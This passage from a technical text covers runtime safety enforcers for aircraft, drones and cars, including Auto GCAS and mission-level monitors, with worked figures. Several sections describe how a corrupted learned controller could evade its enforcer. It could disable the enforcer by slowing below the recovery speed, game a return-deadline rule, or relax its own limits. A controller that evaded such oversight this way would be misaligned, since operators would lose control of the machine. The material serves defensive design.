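The flights are good evidence that the Test Pilot School can safely test immature agents with this aircraft, its pilots and its range. An uncrewed aircraft in ordinary airspace has neither the pilots nor the range. With the figures above, removing the pilot alone raises the risk to one accident in 5,000 flights. If each flight lasts an hour and the agent does not improve, meeting the commercial threshold of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would require the trips to miss no more than one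 case in 200 million.

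## What enforcement costs the mission

The X-62A's trips would miss fewer dangerous cases if engineers set them to fire earlier. They would also interrupt more manoeuvres that were never dangerous, and the test team learns little about an agent from a flight full of needless recoveries. An enforcer can cost a mission something in four ways:

- *Lost permissiveness.* The enforcer rules out some behaviour that is truly safe, so the machine never gets to use it.
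- *False interventions.* The enforcer overrides a command that would have done no harm.
- *Deadlock.* The machine keeps to every limit but can no longer make progress. Robots that move among people had this trouble often enough for researchers to name it the "freezing robot" problem.
- *Missed objectives.* The machine keeps moving safely and still doesn't finish its task. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that failed to find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and settled for the off-ramp.

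### How much of the site stays open

Suppose the quarry drone works in a square with sides of 1 km and must not cross any edge. At 20 m/s, the simple switch that looks only at position and speed takes over 44.05 metres from the boundary. The drone therefore has full freedom of command, in every direction, only in the part of the square that is at least that far from all four edges. If $L$ is the side of the square and $m$ the margin, that part is

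$$\left(\frac{L - 2m}{L}\right)^2$$

of the whole. The last column gives the same figure for a smaller site.

| Speed | Margin | Time to fly 1 km | Free area, 1 km square | Free area, 200 m square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 44.05 m | 50 s | 83% | 31% |
| 10 m/s | 12.05 m | 100 s | 95% | 77% |
| 5 m/s | 3.55 m | 200 s | 99% | 93% |

A drone can reach more of the site if it flies slowly, but the survey takes longer. Suppose the survey needs 25 strips of 1 km each. At 20 m/s, a drone with a 25-minute battery can fly 30 km, enough to finish on one charge. At 10 m/s it can fly only 15 km and has to land for a second battery. The operator would probably accept the wider margin needed at 20 m/s in the 1 km square, but would have little choice except to slow down in the 200-metre square.

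The drone can still use the outer strip when it flies parallel to an edge. Its speed towards that edge is then zero, and in still air the switch doesn't intervene until the drone is 5 centimetres away. An operator can therefore survey the edges by flying along them, and keep the turns at the ends of the strips out of the margin.

Most of this cost comes from the drone's brakes. At less than 44.05 metres, a tenth of a second of full acceleration would take the drone out of its maximal safe set, so even a perfect filter would leave it full freedom over only the same 83 per cent. The perfect filter and the switch differ only inside the strip. At 43 metres, the filter allows any acceleration up to about 2.45 m/s², while the switch allows only full braking.

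Permissiveness measures that difference. A drone flying straight at one edge of the site at 20 m/s is safe if it is at least 40 metres from that edge, and the switch does not intervene if it is at least 44.05 metres away. Across the width of the site, the switch therefore permits 99.6 per cent of the safe positions. A better enforcer could add at most about four metres of usable space, while brakes twice as strong would add twenty.

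The designer's assumptions can restrict the mission far more than the switch does. If the margin has to cover a wind that cancels 4 of the 5 m/s² of braking, the stopping distance it allows for grows to 200 metres and the free area falls to 36 per cent at best, even on calm days.

### Counting false interventions

Hobbs and colleagues suggest comparing enforcers by how many seconds the backup is in control, by how much it changes the commands, by whether it acts only near a limit, and by the size of the safe set. A direct measure of false interventions is the false rejection rate:

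$$\text{FRR} = \frac{\text{harmless commands that the enforcer rejected}}{\text{all harmless commands}}.$$

The effect of a 2 per cent false-intervention rate depends greatly on whether the rate is per command or per flight. If an enforcer checks ten commands a second and rejects 2 per cent of the harmless ones, a drone has about 300 false interventions on a 25-minute flight. If the rate is per flight, only one flight in fifty has any.

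Outside a simulator, the numerator is hard to observe because an override prevents anyone from seeing what the original command would have done. Engineers have to record that command and simulate it afterwards. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on robots that improve their own software, also recommends separate records of proposed and executed actions, because frequent corrections can hide an unsafe controller. It also warns that an operator who raises the alarm threshold merely to get fewer interventions can conceal a decline in safety.

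Even when false interventions are rare, they can make up nearly all interventions. Suppose pilots fly into mortal danger once in 100,000 hours and a protective system makes one needless recovery in 1,000 hours. The pilots will see a hundred needless recoveries for each real rescue. If a poor learned controller replaced the pilots and flew into danger much more often, most of the same system's interventions might be correct.

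*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends reporting false alarms together with safety margins, delays, task success and successful recoveries. According to the paper, an enforcer that often stops the machine needlessly has not resolved the trade-off between safety and usefulness.

### Auto GCAS: a system that waits

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the best-known service record of any enforcer. It is a Simplex switch with a human pilot as the main controller. In 2016 it recovered an F-16 whose student pilot had passed out. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Two voice warnings in the cockpit and three radio calls from his instructor didn't help because he was unconscious.

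Auto GCAS repeatedly predicts the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up at 5 g. According to AFRL, it relies on satellite positioning and a digital terrain map. If the predicted path comes within a safety buffer of the terrain, the system flies the manoeuvre, and it returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground. Engineers can verify a single manoeuvre in advance, older flight computers can handle it, and pilots recognise it from training. A sister system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine manoeuvres.

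Its designers ranked three requirements, in this order:

1. Do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft.
2. Do not interfere with the mission.
3. Prevent collisions.

Avoiding collisions comes last among the requirements for Auto GCAS. The first requirement exists because a recovery can itself be fatal. If the inertial sensors failed, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore does nothing when a subsystem it depends on has failed. It also stays inactive during aerial refuelling, at very low speed and at an excessive angle of attack. To meet the second requirement, it stays inactive during landings and the pilot can switch it off.

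Pilots can turn the system off, which explains much of the ranking. Suppose a more cautious version would prevent 99.5 per cent of ground collisions instead of 98, but annoyed pilots so much that they left it off on one flight in ten. If those flights were as dangerous as the rest, it would prevent only about 90 per cent. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot thought a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

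The designers needed to know how late a recovery must start for pilots not to consider it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and began a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. The result was a limit of 1.5 seconds. Pilots do not consider a recovery a nuisance if the system starts it less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

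Take a jet that dives at 30 degrees and 200 m/s over flat ground with its wings already level. At constant speed, a 5 g pull-up follows an arc with a radius of roughly

$$R = \frac{V^2}{(n-1)\,g} = \frac{200^2}{4 \times 9.81} \approx 1{,}020 \text{ m},$$

and the jet loses $R(1-\cos 30^\circ)$, or about 137 metres, before it levels out. It is descending at 100 m/s. A recovery that starts 1.5 seconds before the last moment therefore starts at about 287 metres and levels out 150 metres above the ground. The designers have to fit the recovery, with its allowance for errors in the map and the prediction, between those two heights.

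Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, note that earlier designs had defined a nuisance by height instead of time. This worked badly because a fixed clearance of 150 metres leaves 1.5 seconds before impact in the example's 30-degree dive, but 8.6 seconds in a 5-degree descent at the same speed. On a low-level flight, the system would pull up constantly.

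Pilots can also give up some protection for more freedom by switching from "norm" mode, which has buffers suited to most flying, to "min" mode, which shrinks them for very low flight. But a programme official quoted by DefenceTalk says that adjustments since 2010 to the trajectory predictions, buffers and other features have both widened the protection and reduced the potential for nuisance. More accurate predictions allow designers to shrink the buffers without adding risk.

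The published record is stronger on rescues than on false interventions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Both pages are undated, so the difference may only mean that one is older. AFRL also says the system can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths that occur when a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, an estimate based on past accidents. Checking that figure in service would also require a count of such crashes that happened with the system switched on.

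The public evidence on false interventions comes from testing. The F-16 test team made over 1,600 automatic recoveries in more than 141 flight hours, nearly all of them presumably deliberate. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports that the aircraft flew low enough on the last flight to kick up dirt from the desert floor, and that a Lockheed engineer on board reported no nuisance activations. Auto GCAS records each activation, so the Air Force should be able to count the needless ones in ordinary service, but no such count appears to be public.

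Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots, who said they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked two arrowheads on the head-up display that come together as a recovery approaches. The interviewers were concerned that a pilot who can see exactly how close the system is to acting could use the display to fly lower than before, offsetting the added safety with added risk. The interviews are useful evidence about acceptance, but new pilots may think differently from these 15 test pilots.

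A civil version has to meet the same two demands. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, a study sponsored by the US aviation regulator, want proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour is minimal, and a limit on nuisance. An experimental system for light aircraft showed "low nuisance" over 53 flights and 61.3 hours. Even zero false recoveries in that time would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of one every 20 hours. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, say that research on ground collisions has neglected nuisance. The problem is pressing with barrier functions, because a gently tuned barrier filter starts to correct the pilot long before it has to.

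The ranking suits a main controller that is competent and honest, as F-16 pilots nearly always are. It would be a poor fit for a network that may be corrupted. Such a network must have no access to the off switch and no way to create the conditions in which the system stays inactive. For example, a network that could slow the aircraft below the minimum speed for a recovery could disable its own enforcer.

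### When the vehicle is safe and the mission still fails

Auto GCAS can wait to intervene because a late pull-up is enough to prevent the collision. Many mission failures cannot be fixed that late. Suppose the quarry drone has 90 seconds of battery left and is 1,200 metres from its pad along the route it must fly. At 20 m/s, it needs 60 seconds to get home. If the network commands another 400 metres outward, the drone stays inside the fence and clear of obstacles the whole way, but it ends up with 70 seconds of battery for an 80-second flight home.

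Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, built an enforcer that looks for this kind of mistake. It describes a mission by the checkpoints a car must pass, the goal, the restricted zones and the remaining fuel budget. Let $S_p$ be the states in which the vehicle meets its driving limits, such as the distance to other cars, and $S_m$ those from which it can still complete the mission. The enforcer simulates the proposed command for $H$ steps and accepts it only if every predicted state lies in

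$$S_p \cap S_m.$$

Otherwise a fallback controller keeps the lane and slows down.

The experiment tested the idea in a simple motorway simulator by corrupting the high-level commands. Some faults made the car skip a checkpoint, some sent it into a restricted zone, and some delayed it too long to finish. Each method was tested in 108 runs.

| Method | Mission success | Restricted-zone violations | Fallbacks per run |
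|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcer | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle limits only | 0.44 | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Collision-avoidance program (ORCA) | 0.40 | 0.41 | 49.6 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 0.44 | 0.29 | 30.3 |
| Vehicle limits and mission, with look-ahead | 0.73 | 0.15 | 5.4 |

The Simplex baseline had no information about checkpoints, zones or fuel, so it could not have detected these faults. Its score confirms that vehicle safety and mission success are different, but it isn't evidence against Simplex itself. The monitor in the fourth row is more informative because it checked the mission rules. It intervened about 30 times per run but saved no additional missions, because by the time it could detect that a rule was at risk, it was usually too late to prevent the failure.

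The number of prediction steps, $H$, had a similar effect. Increasing $H$ from 1 to 4 reduced the full method's fallbacks from 16.8 to 5.2 per run and raised mission completion from 52 to 72 per cent, because intervening early reduced the need for later interventions.

In a small trial with 36 runs per method, a pretrained neural network generated the commands. The success rate was 0.28 for the network alone, 0.25 with the vehicle-only Simplex switch and 0.75 with the mission check.

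Tsai and Hariri also measured false rejections, on runs without injected faults. The rate was 1 per cent at $H = 1$, 8 per cent at $H = 4$, 11 per cent at $H = 6$ and 2 per cent at $H = 8$. They recommend $H = 4$ as the best compromise, but in their own results $H = 8$ rejected fewer harmless commands, had a slightly higher success rate under faults and completed every fault-free mission. At $H = 4$, about one fault-free mission in six failed. The scores in this test are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests only six runs per setting, so neither choice has much support.

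Tsai and Hariri analysed 30 failed runs, and the fallback controller had taken over in all of them. In 24, the vehicle also broke a driving limit. Heavy traffic contributed to 21 of the failures, and in 9 the mission check reacted late or not at all. Tsai and Hariri conclude that recovery is more of a bottleneck than detection. The fallback controller can only keep the vehicle in its lane and slow it down, so it cannot plan a new route to a missed checkpoint.

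A violation rate of 0.15 over 108 runs means the car entered a restricted zone in about 16 runs, but only 6 of the failed runs include such an entry. Some runs with a violation therefore seem to have counted as successes. If so, the mission success rate of 0.73 overstates how often the car completed its mission without entering a restricted zone.

The experiment also used only three random seeds and three arrangements of the checkpoints, so the 108 runs are less varied than they might appear. The researchers wrote both the faults and the monitor, and the monitor received exact information about zones, traffic and fuel. The gain from 0.44 to 0.73 is too large to be chance, but a real car would have to estimate this information and would encounter mission failures that nobody had listed.

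### Leaving the safe set with a deadline for return

Some controllers can learn only by approaching or crossing a limit. When a car is driven gently, its controller can't tell whether the road is icy until the car brakes hard enough to slip a little. If an enforcer prevents every slip, the controller can't learn how much grip the car has, and the designer must always assume the lowest grip.

One proposal is to permit a brief departure on condition that the machine returns in time. If "in" means that the machine is inside its normal set and $D$ is the longest permitted absence, the rule in signal temporal logic is

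$$G\big(\neg\text{in} \rightarrow F_{[0,D]}\,\text{in}\big).$$

This can't apply to the maximal safe set, because a drone that is 30 metres from the fence and flying towards it at 20 m/s will cross it whatever the deadline. Either the normal set has to be smaller than the maximal one, or the limit has to be one that the machine can briefly exceed without damage, such as a motor temperature.

*Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) argues for basing safety on a robot's ability to recover. Conventional filters keep the machine away from the edge of its safe set, which reduces performance, and they need a model that engineers can trust throughout the set. The paper instead certifies a trusted recovery behaviour and lets the main controller be aggressive, learned or experimental, as long as the robot can still recover. It proves that, within a certain tube of states, the robot's error shrinks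 exponentially once recovery starts. Engineers can use the rate to calculate a deadline for recovery. If an error of 1 metre shrinks as $e^{-2t}$, it falls to 10 centimetres in $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 10$, or about 1.15 seconds.

*Filtering for Liveness* (2026) enforces the deadline with a filter. The designer picks a base set and a backup controller, and the filter keeps the machine in states from which the backup can return it to the base set within a time $T_b$. Suppose the base set is the area with good radio reception and $T_b$ is 20 seconds. A drone flying outwards at 20 m/s needs 4 seconds to stop and 4 more to regain its speed in the other direction. It can be up to 240 metres beyond the radio area before it has to turn back, whereas a filter that required constant good reception would stop it at the edge.

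The machine may also have to return to its safe set while it is still learning its own dynamics. *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) simulated a system that starts outside its safe set with some of its parameters unknown. An adaptive controller that estimated these parameters during the run brought the system back inside after 0.53 seconds. With a controller that did not account for the unknown parameters, the system entered the set after 0.71 seconds, but left again and ended far outside. A rule that sets a deadline for returning should therefore also require the machine to stay inside for some time afterwards.

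The adaptive controller was guaranteed to return within 2.32 seconds, more than four times as long as it actually took. An operator who could tolerate only 2 seconds outside would have to reject the controller based on that guarantee, even though it needed only about half a second. This is also a loss of permissiveness, but measured in seconds instead of metres.

The rule above is weak against an attacker. A corrupted controller could stay outside for 2 seconds, return for a tenth of a second and leave again, and so spend 95 per cent of the flight outside without missing a deadline. The designer would also need to limit the total time outside, and the enforcer would have to take over early enough to carry out the return itself.

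### Training with the enforcer switched on

Enforcers also protect machines during training, but this can keep a network from learning to act safely itself. Suppose a drone trains with a predictive filter that imposes braking of 2.5 m/s² at 41 metres and 20 m/s. The network may command full acceleration, constant speed or gentle braking, but the filter substitutes the same 2.5 m/s² each time, so the drone flies the same path and collects the same reward. Nothing in the reward teaches the network to brake, so the command it gives at that point after training is largely a matter of chance.

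The drone still stops while the filter is in place. If somebody removes the filter because the drone had no accidents in training, the drone may head for the fence at full speed. *Who Improves the Robot?* makes the general point that removing a filter after training also removes its enforcement, and the early shields had to stay in place for the same reason.

A designer can discourage the habit by subtracting a charge for each correction:

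$$r - c\,\lVert u_{act} - u_{des}\rVert.$$

The network then gets more reward if it proposes the safe command itself. But if the penalty $c$ is too large, the network avoids places where the filter might act, including parts of the quarry it was supposed to photograph. Training without a filter and adding one later prevents this, but the network then has no practice in flying with its commands altered. Hobbs and colleagues describe the right way to include an enforcer in training as an open research question.

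Engineers can easily test for dependence in a simulator by flying the finished network over the same routes with the enforcer on and with it off, and counting the violations. The enforcer's proof still holds for a dependent network because it covers every command, but the system loses a layer of protection. In the earlier accident estimate, the agent put the aircraft in danger on one flight in five, and the trips and the pilot caught nearly all of those cases. If the agent had learned to leave every recovery to the trips, it would put the aircraft in danger on every flight, and accidents would be five times as frequent. Dependence also matters whenever somebody loosens the limits, because the network may not have learned to avoid danger on its own.

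### Who may change the limits

The simplest policy is to fix the limits before the flight. The designer and the regulator have authority over them and must review any change. The proof covers one set of limits, and neither an operator in a hurry nor an attacker with the operator's stolen password can change them. The X-62A team could change its agents overnight because the trips stayed the same.

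The drawback of fixed limits is that the designer has to foresee every situation. A fixed boundary may stop a drone with a failing battery from landing in an empty field beside it. Fixed limits also have to suit the worst day of the year, so the drone in the windy-day example is kept out of nearly two thirds of its site all year. They fit best where they protect people outside the operation, such as drivers on the road beyond the fence, who have not agreed to let an operator put them at risk.

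A second policy lets the operator relax a limit. The "norm" and "min" modes of Auto GCAS give that authority to the pilot, who can see the weather and knows why the flight has to be low. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn the system off helped pilots trust it. An operator can also break a deadlock that no rule covers, for example by confirming that the object in front of a stopped robot is a plastic bag.

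But the person who gains from relaxing the limit is often the one who decides. A survey crew that is behind schedule has a reason to choose the smaller margin, and a margin reduced for one difficult strip may stay reduced for the season. An attacker could also reduce it by forging a message. These risks shrink if the operator can choose only among settings that engineers have already verified. The quarry drone could have a windy-day margin and a calm-day margin, each with its own proof, and accept the calm-day margin only while a wind gauge on the site reads below a set limit. The choice could expire after each flight, so that the crew has to make it again. The operator's choice must reach the enforcer by a route that doesn't pass through the learned controller's computer, because otherwise the controller could relax its own limit.

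Under a third policy, the limits tighten when the machine loses contact with its operator. While the radio works, the operator can notice the drone behaving oddly and call it back. Without the radio, the enforcer is the only check left, so it makes sense to make its task easier. The drone might slow to 10 m/s and withdraw behind an inner boundary 100 metres inside the fence. Nobody decides this during the flight, so the authority lies with whoever wrote the rule before take-off.

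The switch to tighter limits itself needs a proof. If the radio fails while a drone is hovering 50 metres from the fence, the drone is then 50 metres outside the new boundary. An enforcer that immediately treated the new limit as a hard constraint would have no permitted command. The rule has to give the drone time to comply, in this case about seven seconds at no more than 10 m/s, and the designer has to check that the drone can comply in that time from every state the looser limits allow.

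The designer also has to choose how long the signal must be silent before it counts as lost. With a threshold of one second, a drone will retreat unnecessarily each time a rock face briefly blocks the signal. A drone flying at 20 m/s will travel 200 metres with nobody able to stop it if the threshold is ten seconds. If the old limits come back automatically when the signal returns, an intermittent link will make the drone retreat and advance repeatedly, so it may be better to wait for the operator to confirm.

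An attacker can trigger the tighter limits with a radio jammer, much as a corrupted network can make an enforcer stop the mission. In the 1 km square, the inner boundary leaves 64 per cent of the site, so jamming removes more than a third of the survey. Jamming can't open ground that was closed before, but it could if the policy loosened the limits when contact with the operator was lost.
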